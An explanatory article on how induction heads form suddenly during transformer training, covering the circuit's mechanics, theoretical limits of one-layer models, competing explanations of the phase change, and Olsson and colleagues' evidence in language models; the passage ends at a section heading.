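# The sudden formation of induction heads during training

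## How an induction head copies from context

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It continues patterns from earlier in the same text. If "A B" has already appeared and "A" appears again, the induction head raises the probability that "B" comes next. It depends on another component in an earlier layer, and the two tend to appear abruptly during training. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) first described the mechanism, in very small models at the AI company Anthropic. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internal numbers which computation it performs.

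### Tokens, loss and gradient descent

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

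The training loss at a position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform guess gives a loss of about 10.8. An even split between two candidates, one of them correct, gives 0.69, and certainty in the correct token gives 0.

Gradient descent then lowers the average loss *L* in small steps. It changes each weight *w*, meaning each adjustable number in the network, by the rule

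$$w \leftarrow w - \lambda \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where λ is a small constant, the learning rate. A weight therefore moves only to the extent that nudging it, with all the other weights left where they are, would change the loss. Nothing in the rule mentions attention heads or repeated patterns. If an induction head forms, it forms because each step on the way there reduced the loss a little, or at least did not raise it much.

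### Attention heads and the residual stream

Each position in the text has its own vector, called the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits. The stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while a single head typically works in 64 or 128, so one vector can hold several pieces of information without them interfering with one another.

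A layer usually has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The MLP transforms each position's vector separately, and only the attention heads move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues left the MLPs out of their models, which made the mathematics much easier to follow.

A head has four weight matrices. From the residual stream $x_i$ at position *i* it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then scores each earlier position *j*, and position *i* itself, by the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. In the standard formula, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give it, the softmax acts on the scores divided by the square root of the head's dimension, $d_{\text{head}}$, and the attention weight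 is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}$$

The head averages the values with these weights, and the fourth matrix writes the result back into the stream at position *i*:

$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues observed from these formulas that the query and key matrices determine where a head reads, and the value and output matrices determine what it carries over from there. The two jobs use separate weights, so a head can do one well and fail at the other.

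### The circuit on one example

Suppose a model reads the text "Zarn Vole arrived and Zarn", with each word as one token for simplicity. The name is invented, so training cannot have taught the model that "Vole" follows "Zarn". A reader would still guess "Vole" next, and so would a model with an induction circuit, which consists of the two cooperating heads.

The previous-token head is in an early layer. At each position, it attends to the token just before and adds information about that token to the current position's residual stream. The residual stream there then contains information about both the current token and the one before it.

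| Position | Token | Record written by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zarn | none |
| 2 | Vole | Zarn |
| 3 | arrived | Vole |
| 4 | and | arrived |
| 5 | Zarn | and |

The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5, it forms its query from the current token, "Zarn", and its keys from the records. The only record of "Zarn" is at position 2, so the head attends to "Vole", the token right after the earlier "Zarn". It then copies "Vole" to position 5 in a form that raises the logit of "Vole". Elhage and colleagues say the central trick is that "the key is computed from tokens shifted one token back".

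The algebra shows exactly where the two heads meet. Write $e$ for an embedding, and mark the matrices of the previous-token head "prev" and those of the induction head "ind". Leaving out position information and all other components, the stream at position 2 after the early layer is

$$x_2 = e_{\text{Vole}} + W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}} e_{\text{Zarn}}$$

The induction head multiplies this by its own key matrix, so the previous-token head's output becomes part of the induction head's key. The score between positions 5 and 2 then contains the term

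$$(W_Q^{\text{ind}} e_{\text{Zarn}})^\top \, W_K^{\text{ind}} W_O^{\text{prev}} W_V^{\text{prev}} \, e_{\text{Zarn}}$$

with "Zarn" at both ends. If training has shaped the matrices in between so that the term is large when the two tokens are the same and small when they differ, the head matches any token against any record, including tokens it has never seen together. Elhage and colleagues named this kind of link K-composition, because one head feeds another's key. (Heads can also feed a later head's query or its value.) Notice that the term is a product of matrices from two different heads. Set any one of them to zero and the whole term is zero, however good the others are.

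The softmax concentrates attention on the matching position when its score is well above the others. Suppose the match raises the score of position 2 to 5 and the other four scores are 0. Position 2 then receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or 97% of the attention. If the match raised the score only to 1, position 2 would receive 40%, compared with 20% with no match at all.

The previous-token head has to find the preceding token by its position, regardless of content. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) examines how this works in a 12-layer language model with 127 million parameters. The model uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position. If the queries and keys are otherwise the same everywhere, the attention score depends only on the distance between them, and the head can make it peak at a distance of one. The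 MLP in the model's first layer provides the constant signal this requires by adding nearly the same vector at every position. When the researchers set that MLP's output to zero, the main previous-token head's attention to the preceding token fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and one of the induction heads also failed. When they instead replaced the output with its average, which keeps only the constant part, both heads kept working.

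The same study shows most clearly that the induction head depends on previous-token heads. Removing both of them reduced the induction head's attention to the correct position from 0.70 to 0.01.

The trained weights of a minimal model largely match what the algebra suggests. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs, to give the label of an item after a list of item–label pairs. They rewrote its matrices in terms of tokens and positions. The first layer's scores were concentrated on entries that link each position to the one before it. The second layer's scores were concentrated on entries where the current token equals the token the first layer had fetched. The output matrix was concentrated on entries that turn a fetched token into a prediction of that same token.

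In larger networks, the circuit can involve more than two heads. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found three previous-token heads feeding several induction heads in a two-layer network, with no one-to-one pairing between them. Elhage and colleagues first reported that the induction heads in their example model drew on a single early head, but a software error had affected their diagram. The corrected version still shows the previous-token link, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

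### Matching and copying

The circuit performs two operations, matching and copying. In matching, the previous-token head writes a record that the induction head uses, through its query and key matrices, to attend to the right position. In copying, the induction head's value and output matrices, together with the unembedding, turn the attended token into a prediction of that token.

Position 2 holds both "Vole" and the record of "Zarn", but the head should copy only "Vole" to the output. The value matrix must therefore read the part of the stream that holds the position's own token, while the key matrix reads the part that holds the record. Fittschen and colleagues set this up by hand in an otherwise random network, with one 64-dimensional subspace for the current token and another for the preceding one. Before any training, the four induction heads they built put between 0.74 and 0.81 of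 their attention on the correct position.

A head can perform either operation without the other. If it matches but does not copy, it attends to "Vole" without changing the prediction. Heads that copy without matching are common, and they promote whatever tokens they happen to attend to. Elhage and colleagues looked for copying in a one-layer model by testing whether, on the whole, the tokens a head attends to raise their own logits. They checked for positive eigenvalues in the matrix that maps attended tokens to logits, which they present as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. Ten of the model's twelve heads appeared to copy to a significant degree, though the model had no induction heads.

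Singh and colleagues designed their training task to separate matching from copying. Each sequence showed two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then another image of one of the two characters. The network had to give that character's label, and the labels changed at random from sequence to sequence. The researchers tested whether matching generalized by using characters that were not in the training data, and tested copying by using pairs of labels that had not appeared together in training. The trained network did well on both tests.

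### Why one layer is not enough

Without an earlier layer, the key at "Vole" can depend only on "Vole" and its position, and the query at the final "Zarn" can depend only on "Zarn" and its position. Nothing at "Vole" marks it as the word that came after "Zarn". Muşat and colleagues describe the two positions as initially sharing no information.

A one-layer model has difficulty copying the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. For example, "Zarn Vole Mip Teck Zarn" should continue with "Vole", and "Mip Vole Zarn Teck Zarn" should continue with "Teck". In a one-layer model, the final query is the same in both texts, and so are the keys at "Vole" and "Teck". Every head must therefore divide its attention between "Vole" and "Teck" in the same ratio in both texts. A head can detect whether the earlier "Zarn" was in position 1 or 3, but there is no later head to use that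 information to attend to the word after that "Zarn".

According to Elhage and colleagues, one-layer models instead learn a large table of skip-trigrams, which are rules of the form "if A occurred somewhere earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". These rules can imitate induction for some words because of how they are tokenized. For example, "Ralph" is a single token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. On seeing "R", a head can attend back to the whole name and promote "alph". But the association between the pieces is fixed in the weights. The table is also crude because one set of matrices links A to B and another links A to C, so a head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay".

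Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned the limit into a theorem. Their task requires the model to output, at each position, whatever followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They measure a transformer's size as *hmp*: the number of heads *h*, times the embedding dimension *m*, times the bits of numerical precision *p*. Any one-layer transformer that solves the task on inputs of length *n* must have

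$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

meaning that its size grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed dimension suffice, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of *n*. The gap between the two is exponential.

In the proof, Alice holds a string of *k* bits, Bob holds the number of one bit he wants to learn, and only Alice may send a message. She has to send at least *k* bits, since she cannot tell which one Bob needs. They write a text together in which Alice's bits fill every second place, and Bob puts a marker symbol just before the bit he wants and zeros before the others. The text ends with the marker again, so a model that solves the induction task outputs Bob's bit. In a one-layer model, each head's output at the final position is a weighted average over tokens, and Alice can work out her tokens' share of it without knowing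 Bob's. She therefore only has to send one average vector and one total weight per head, which takes on the order of *hmp* bits. If *hmp* were much smaller than *k*, Bob could learn his bit from a message shorter than *k* bits, which is impossible. The argument fails for a two-layer model because the first layer has already mixed each of Alice's bits with Bob's symbol beside it, so the second layer's sums can't be split into Alice's part and Bob's.

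The theorem concerns how *hmp* must grow with the length of the text, and it rules out little at ordinary model sizes. A single layer with 12 heads, an embedding dimension of 768 and 16-bit numbers has an *hmp* of about 147,000, far more than the bound requires for a text of 2,048 tokens. The evidence that models of ordinary size need a second layer therefore comes from experiments. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in their two-layer models but none in their one-layer models, and Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task while two-layer ones learned it. For text from Markov chains (random sequences in which each token depends on a fixed number of those before it), *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough even when the match has to cover several preceding tokens instead of one.

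### Learning from the input and learning in the weights

A model can predict "Obama" after "Barack" because training stored the association in its weights. Researchers call this in-weights learning, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the text. Predicting "Vole" after "Zarn" is in-context learning, because the model gets the association from the current input. Its weights don't change, so the association is lost when the next text begins.

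Researchers measure in-context learning in two quite different ways. Some give a model a few worked examples of a task, such as translation, and test whether it handles a new example. Others measure how much lower the loss is on tokens late in a text than on tokens early in it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses the difference in loss because it doesn't require choosing a task, although it doesn't isolate any particular skill.

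An induction head applies a rule, "find what followed this token last time", that gradient descent stored in the weights during training. Only the content it copies comes from the context.

### Recognizing an induction head

Tracing matrices by hand is feasible in a model with two layers and no MLPs, and much harder in a large one. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined the induction head by its behavior. They take a sequence of random tokens, repeat it, and look for a head with two properties:

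- *Prefix matching.* The head attends to earlier tokens that came right after a previous occurrence of the current token.
- *Copying.* The head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

In ordinary prose, a head might attend to "Vole" merely because surnames tend to follow first names, and this skip-trigram could be mistaken for induction. Random sequences rule this out because every token is equally likely to come next until the repetition starts. Elhage and colleagues had already used such sequences, repeated three times, as the hardest test of their account, and the induction heads passed. By design, the test measures only literal repetition, but Olsson and colleagues suspect that in larger models the same heads also complete looser patterns, where the earlier tokens merely resemble the present ones.

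Many studies measure only prefix matching, because attention weights are easy to read off, and leave out copying, the other half of the definition. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces components of language models back to the training examples that shaped them, found that a score for matching alone was worse than a score for the whole head at identifying the examples that promote induction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applied both criteria to every head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and only seven heads met both.

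Both properties also come in degrees, so researchers have to choose a threshold. Fittschen and colleagues tested models on sequences of 128 random tokens, each repeated once, and counted a head as an induction head if it put more than 0.3 of its attention, on average, on the correct position. A randomly initialized model scores about 0.006 on this measure. If a head's score rises from there to 0.7 during training, there is no obvious point at which it becomes an induction head, and the reported time of its formation depends partly on the threshold.

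## Three explanations of the sudden change, and what each predicts

Gradient descent changes each weight a little at a time. Yet on tasks that need an induction circuit, the loss often stays almost level for a long stretch of training and then drops quickly. The level stretch is called the plateau, and the drop is the transition, which many papers call a phase change.

Singh and colleagues recorded a clear example on their task with two labelled characters. There were five possible labels, so a network that has learned nothing has an accuracy of 20% and a loss of 1.61. Their network stayed for a while at an accuracy of 50% and a loss of 0.69. It had learned to give the two labels in the context about equal probability, but not to pick the one that belonged to the character it had to label. Then the loss fell to almost zero and the accuracy rose to 99.99%, while heads in the second layer came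 to attend to the correct label.

The plateau therefore came after some learning, and the weights kept changing throughout it. An explanation has to cover both the long period when those changes barely affect the loss and the short period when they affect it a lot.

### What trains a part that does not yet help?

According to Singh and colleagues, researchers often attribute the transition to the interaction between two heads in different layers. Presumably, neither head lowers the loss on its own, because the induction head needs the records that the previous-token head writes, and no other later head reads them.

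If that is right, it's hard to see how training builds the circuit. To a first approximation, the circuit's effect on the prediction depends on the product *pm*, where *p* is how well the previous-token head writes its records and *m* is how well the induction head matches against them. The gradient for *p* is therefore proportional to *m*, and the gradient for *m* is proportional to *p*, so if both are zero, neither will change.

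Induction heads may start to form because even an untrained head carries a little information about the preceding token. Training begins from random weights, and an untrained head spreads its attention roughly evenly over the tokens it can see. At position 20, about a twentieth of what it carries comes from position 19. That is a very poor record of the preceding token, but it gives the matching weights a faint signal to learn from.

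A part of the circuit may also be useful for something other than induction. In ordinary prose, the last two words predict the next one better than the last word alone, so a previous-token head can lower the loss before any induction head exists. This explanation applies less to Singh and colleagues' task, where the labels are random and a record of which character preceded a label is useful only for matching. Copying could still help without matching, because a head that attended equally to both labels and copied them would lower the loss from 1.61 to 0.69.

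### The three accounts

Conjunctive completion holds that the network learns the parts of the circuit separately, and that the circuit has no effect until the last part is in place. The parts form for different reasons and at different times, and the plateau lasts until the slowest one has formed. The softmax makes this more plausible, because a weak match shifts far less attention than a strong one, as in the "Zarn Vole" example. But the account explains the plateau better than it explains the speed of the drop. If the last part grew slowly, the loss would fall slowly too, so the account also needs a reason why the last part forms quickly.

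Coupled growth explains both the plateau and the drop, without requiring anything special to happen at the transition. The network learns each part faster as the others improve, so all the parts improve together. At the start every part is weak, which keeps the gradients for the others small. The gradients grow as the parts strengthen, but progress looks flat for a long time. For example, a quantity that starts at one ten-thousandth of its final size and doubles every 1,000 steps takes about 13,300 steps to reach that size, and it grows from a quarter of its final size to all of it in the last 2,000.

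Coupled growth can be read as a kind of completion, since the circuit still needs all its parts before it works well. The two accounts differ on how the parts develop during the plateau. Under conjunctive completion, each part would develop in much the same way even if the others were missing, whereas under coupled growth it would hardly develop at all.

Some cases fit both completion and coupling. Muşat and colleagues proved that just 19 numbers describe everything the weights of a simplified two-layer transformer can do during training. They found that three of these numbers make up the induction circuit, one for each of its stages, and that the three always emerge in the same order. Completion could explain this fixed order, but so could coupling in sequence, in which each part has to wait for the previous one to supply a usable gradient.

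During the plateau, the network already has some kind of solution. According to the reorganization explanation, the transition happens when the network replaces that solution or reuses its components for something new. In the most persuasive version, the old solution also causes the plateau. It already provides the easy reductions in loss and uses heads that the new solution needs, so small steps toward the new solution reduce the loss little or not at all until the old one breaks down.

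Some evidence fits reorganization. Singh and colleagues measured how much the first-layer heads contributed to the prediction directly, rather than through the second layer. Early in training, this direct contribution lowered the loss. By the end, removing it reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. But the same thing would happen if the induction circuit had developed independently and made the older heads' contribution redundant. The two explanations differ on whether the old solution's decline helped cause the transition or merely followed from it. In Muşat and colleagues' model, the circuit did not need another solution in order to form. When they allowed only the three circuit parameters to change, the loss followed almost the same course and fell slightly sooner.

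The in-context solution can also be replaced later in training. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes networks in which the in-context strategy appears first because training finds it faster, and is then replaced by a strategy that draws on associations in the weights. "Coopetition" means that the strategies help each other as well as compete. When the example in the context matched the query exactly, training no longer favoured the other strategy in the long run, and the in-context strategy persisted. A network can therefore reorganize later in training even if the induction circuit did not first appear through a reorganization.

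### Four tests

**Are the parts measurable before the transition?** Researchers can look for them with progress measures, which track an internal component even while the loss is flat. One example is how strongly a head attends to the preceding token. Conjunctive completion predicts that every part but the last will be close to full strength late in the plateau. Coupled growth predicts that all the parts will be present but weak, and will strengthen together. Under reorganization, the components of the older solution should be easy to find, while those of the induction circuit may be missing or serving another function.

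A progress measure can be misleading, however. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training), gave each one perfect induction attention, and used the remaining loss to estimate how well the network could copy. This loss also fell abruptly, although copying improves smoothly when the network has perfect attention from the start and has only copying to learn. One part of the network may therefore improve abruptly because it depends on the others, and measurements from an ordinary training run can't establish which part's improvement causes another's.

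Testing whether supplying one part removes the transition requires an intervention during training. Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model depends on it at that checkpoint, not that the formation of the circuit produced the ability. They cite an experiment in which Olsson and colleagues intervened on the circuit's formation by building the previous-token step into the attention computation, so that the circuit could form in a single layer.

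If conjunctive completion is right, giving the model a ready-made version of the part that forms last should make the transition happen earlier, when the next-slowest part is ready. Supplying any other part shouldn't change the timing. If coupled growth is right, supplying any part should speed up the others, and the transition should disappear once only one part is left to learn. If reorganization is right, supplying a part should make little difference while the older solution is still in place.

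The result also depends on what counts as a part. Singh and colleagues divide the circuit into five steps. In the first two, the previous-token head attends to the preceding token and writes the record. In the other three, the induction head reads from the right parts of the residual stream, matches and copies. When Singh and colleagues supplied perfect attention to the preceding token, which is only the first step, a transition remained. That alone doesn't count against conjunctive completion, because another step may have been the last to be learned. It doesn't count against coupled growth either, because four steps were still left to learn.

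**Is an earlier solution dismantled or reused?** Only the reorganization account requires an earlier solution to be dismantled or reused. An old solution may also fade on the other two accounts, but as a result of the new circuit's success. The timing of the fading therefore matters, though an intervention would be more informative. If researchers removed the old solution during the plateau, the persuasive version of the reorganization account would predict an earlier transition, unless the new circuit was going to reuse the removed parts.

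**Do the same heads persist afterwards?** If conjunctive completion or coupled growth is right, the heads that produced the drop in loss should keep the same function, although under coupled growth some weaker duplicates might fade. If reorganization is right, the heads that served the plateau solution should disappear or change function.

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, compared the heads that showed induction attention when the circuit formed with those that showed it at the end of training, in the language models Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Only about a third of the heads in either group were in both. Some strong early heads had lost the pattern, and other heads had acquired it late. Xu then removed groups of heads and found that those that had switched to attending to the first token of the text had dropped out of the circuit, while those that now attended to earlier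 copies of the current token still contributed. A head can therefore lose its induction score and remain part of the mechanism. This is good evidence that the circuit reorganized over the rest of training, which in these models runs to hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, but it is little help in explaining the transition itself.

| Test | Conjunctive completion | Coupled growth | Reorganization |
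|---|---|---|---|
| Are the parts measurable before the transition? | Yes, with all but the last near full strength | Yes, but weak and rising together | Those of the older solution are; those of the new circuit may not be |
| Does supplying one part remove the transition? | The last part brings it forward; any other has no effect | Any part brings it forward; it disappears when only one is left to learn | Little effect while the older solution is in place |
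| Is an earlier solution dismantled or reused? | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes, at the transition |
| Do the same parts persist afterwards? | Yes | Yes, though weaker duplicates may fade | Parts of the older solution disappear or change jobs |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, parts left over from an older solution could give coupled growth a better start than random weights would.

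### Sudden switches in people and small networks

Psychologists face a similar problem in explaining insight, the sudden discovery of a better way to do a task. Because insight seems unlike gradual learning, some have proposed that it depends on a separate mental process. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether gradual learning alone could produce the same behaviour.

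They gave 99 people a cloud of moving dots on each trial and asked them to press one of two keys. At first only the direction of motion determined the right key, and on the hardest trials so few dots moved together that people were right only about 60% of the time. Later, without any announcement, the colour of the dots began to predict the answer too. The researchers counted a person as having switched suddenly if their accuracy on the hardest trials rose more steeply than that of anyone in a control group, for whom colour never predicted the answer. By this standard, 49 of the 99 switched suddenly, after 130 trials on average.

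The 99 networks were about as small as a network can be. Each had one input for motion, $x_m$, and one for colour, $x_c$, and multiplied each input by a weight *w* and a gate *g*:

$$\hat{y} = \text{sign}(g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + \text{noise})$$

Training penalized the absolute size of the gates but not the weights, which pushed the gate of a useless input toward zero. It also added random noise to every update. Forty-six of these networks switched suddenly, after an average of 175 trials.

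The networks that later switched already had larger colour weights when colour became useful, averaging 1.2 compared with 0.4 in the others. Their colour gates were still near zero, so the weights had no visible effect. Löwe and colleagues call this "silent knowledge", but the term overstates it, because colour had been random until then and the weights had grown through accumulated noise. Even so, when the researchers set the weights of a new group of networks to the average sizes found in those that switched, the share of sudden switchers rose to 71%.

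This small network shows elements of all three explanations. A large colour weight went unused until its gate opened, as in conjunctive completion. Once colour was useful, the gate's gradient depended on the weight and the weight's gradient depended on the gate, as in coupled growth. In the networks that switched, the average motion gate shrank from 0.5 to 0.2, so the new strategy partly replaced the old one.

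Löwe and colleagues chose the learning rate to match the average speed of human learning, and the share of networks that switched went from none to all as they increased the noise, so the close numerical agreement with people is less impressive than it looks. Their result still shows that sudden, delayed switches in only some learners need no special mechanism. They make no claim about what insight feels like. The comparison with induction heads is also limited, because colour became useful only partway through the experiment, whereas Singh and colleagues trained their network on the same task throughout.

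## The original observation in language models

Language models trained on ordinary text also go through the transition, although induction is only one of the many skills they are learning. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and carried out more than 50,000 ablations, in each of which they removed one attention head and measured the effect on the model. They found that induction heads form in a short window early in training, just as the models become much better at using context. They also proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. The finding about timing has held up much better than this proposal. They studied the transition partly for safety reasons, because capabilities that appear abruptly are hard to prepare for and this was an abrupt change they could examine closely.

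Twelve of the models were small, with one to six layers, and half of these had no MLPs. The researchers trained them on about 10 billion tokens and saved a snapshot roughly every 50 million. They also trained small models on a second dataset of only books. Six full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters (adjustable weights) to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The researchers used the remaining models to test a change to the architecture.

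### Two measures

The in-context learning score compares the loss at two positions in a text:

$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss on the *n*th token, averaged over 10,000 texts. The later token is usually easier to predict because the model has seen more of the text, so the score is negative, and researchers often quote the size of the drop instead. The loss is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. A drop of 0.4 nats means that the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. The two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but other choices gave similar results.

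Because the score is a difference, it can stay the same while the model improves at both positions. It also doesn't show which tokens became easier to predict. To track this, the researchers picked one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded every snapshot's loss on each token. Two snapshots with the same average loss can have very different lists of per-token losses if they are good at predicting different tokens. The researchers then used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, to reduce each list to two numbers, so that they could plot a model's training as a path in two dimensions.

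### Four changes in one window

Four changes happened together in the models with more than one layer, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token of the context grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Induction heads formed. The loss curve showed a small bump, where it fell more steeply than just before or after. The model's path on the plot of per-token losses also turned sharply. In the small models, these changes came a little earlier, at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. One-layer models showed none of them, and their use of context never improved much.

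The overall loss kept falling before the transition, whereas it levelled off in the small network that Singh and colleagues trained. A language model has other things to learn early on, such as which words tend to follow which. The benefit from context did plateau. Before the transition, the loss largely stopped improving about 50 tokens into a text, and afterwards it kept improving well past that point. It is striking that the change is visible in the overall loss at all, since many skills, including arithmetic, affect too few tokens to noticeably change the average.

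The tokens whose predictions changed are better evidence for induction than the timing of the change. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the window. The phrase "The Dursleys" takes four tokens and occurs several times, and the model became much better at predicting the last of them. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" twice and the model now predicted that name again. Copying what followed "Mrs" earlier would produce this mistake, whereas a general improvement in the model would not. This passage is only an illustration, but the ablations later tested the same idea on the full set of 10,000 tokens.

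The researchers reported no scheduled change in training that matched the window, but the small models' learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, when their transition may already have begun. The rising rate cannot be a sufficient cause, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and no transition. The order of the training data is also unlikely to explain why the timing matched across models. All models trained on a given dataset saw the same texts in the same order, but the small models trained only on books went through the same change.

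### Letting a key include the previous token

In an ordinary one-layer model, the key at "Vole" contains nothing about the "Zarn" before it. Olsson and colleagues designed a "smeared key" architecture in which it can. Each head has one extra trainable number, α, and its key at position *j* becomes a mixture:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

The logistic function σ turns α into a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is 1, the head works as usual. If it is close to 0, the key at each position is almost entirely the previous token's key, so a query for "Zarn" matches at the position of "Vole".

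In the earlier "Zarn Vole" example, the attention score between positions 5 and 2 now contains the term

$$(1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,(W_Q e_{\text{Zarn}})^\top W_K e_{\text{Zarn}}$$

A single number replaces the two matrices of the previous-token head. The model still has to learn this number during training, as well as the match between query and key and the copying.

With smeared keys, a one-layer model went through the transition and learned to use context, and a two-layer model went through it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model did. The researchers had reasoned that if induction were only one of several major causes, only part of the improvement would move earlier, but all of it did. The result shows that ordinary one-layer models fail to improve because their keys lack information about the previous token. It is also the paper's best evidence that the need for a previous-token head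 helps set the time of the transition.

The researchers showed these results only for models with one and two layers. Smeared keys also let a head match particular pairs of tokens, which might improve predictions for reasons unrelated to induction. In OpenAI's GPT-2, the researchers also saw signs of a second mechanism that doesn't start with a previous-token head. Instead, the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the later head then attends one position further on. This mechanism also requires two layers.

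With smeared keys, the transition still happened, but at a different time. The coupled growth explanation predicts this, since the model still had to learn several parts. Conjunctive completion predicts it only if the previous-token head is normally the last part to form. Reorganization predicts little effect, but the shift is only weak evidence against it because smeared keys may also have changed the older solution.

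### Removing heads

The ablations were more direct. The researchers ran a model once and saved all its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every other head forced to keep its saved pattern. This removes what the head contributes to the prediction, directly or through later heads' values, but not its influence on where later heads attend. The ablation therefore tests the induction head but not the previous-token head's part in induction, which is to steer a later head's attention.

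In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the transition until the end of training. The researchers also recorded how the loss on each of 10,000 tokens changed across the transition. Removing an induction head tended to reverse that pattern of changes.

For most other heads, removing the head increased the measured in-context learning, but the damaged model was not really better at using context. Some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or from the context. When a head that helped with predictions from general knowledge is removed, the context makes more of a difference, so the loss at token 50 rises by more than the loss at token 500.

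The researchers found two exceptions they could not explain. One head in the six-layer model without MLPs was not an induction head, yet removing it had an effect similar to undoing the transition. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one induction head moved the score in the opposite direction from removing the others.

Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLPs. In an attention-only model, the logits are nearly a sum of separate contributions from the heads, so removing a head shows roughly what it contributed. When a model has MLPs, removing a head can disrupt an MLP that relied on its output only incidentally. Single ablations can also understate a head's importance if another head does the same job. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) illustrates both problems in eight small open models. Removing the strongest induction head clearly harmed copying from context in three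 of them, but had a weak or statistically insignificant effect in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP in the same layer did about as much harm as removing the head, or more.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described a replication in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. He took two-layer models without MLPs and replaced the heads' attention with idealized patterns. Exact attention to the preceding token recovered 99% of the loss that removing the previous-token head had caused. For the induction head, a simple rule that looked for a match on one token recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two tokens added another 10%. The textbook description therefore covers nearly everything the previous-token head does but leaves out about a quarter of what the induction head does.

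### How far the evidence reaches

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, giving the strongest argument they had for each claim:

| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

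For two-layer models without MLPs, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" adds an argument by elimination. The only other plausible source of in-context learning in these models is a head that copies tokens without matching, but one-layer models also have such heads and don't show the improvement.

The researchers had no ablations for the full-scale models, where a complete set would have taken a lot of computation. Instead, they looked for induction heads that did more than repeat text, and found some in their 13-billion-parameter model. When the model read a translation of an earlier sentence, one of these heads attended to the corresponding word in that sentence. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. When the model had to predict the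 number for a new line, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also passed the test with repeated random tokens. These examples make it plausible that one mechanism serves both literal and abstract patterns, but the researchers chose them by hand, and the examples don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning such heads provide.

The last argument about large models relied on their similarity to small ones. The two looked alike on every measure, so the simplest assumption was that the same mechanism was at work in both. The similarity was puzzlingly close, since the drop in loss between tokens 50 and 500 was about 0.4 nats whether a model had two layers or forty. Large models did predict better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. The score leaves those tokens out, so it is a poor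 measure of how much more a large model gets out of its context. The researchers thought their case was stronger for the time of the transition than for the end of training, because other mechanisms could take over while the score stayed level.

### Why timing alone can't explain the suddenness

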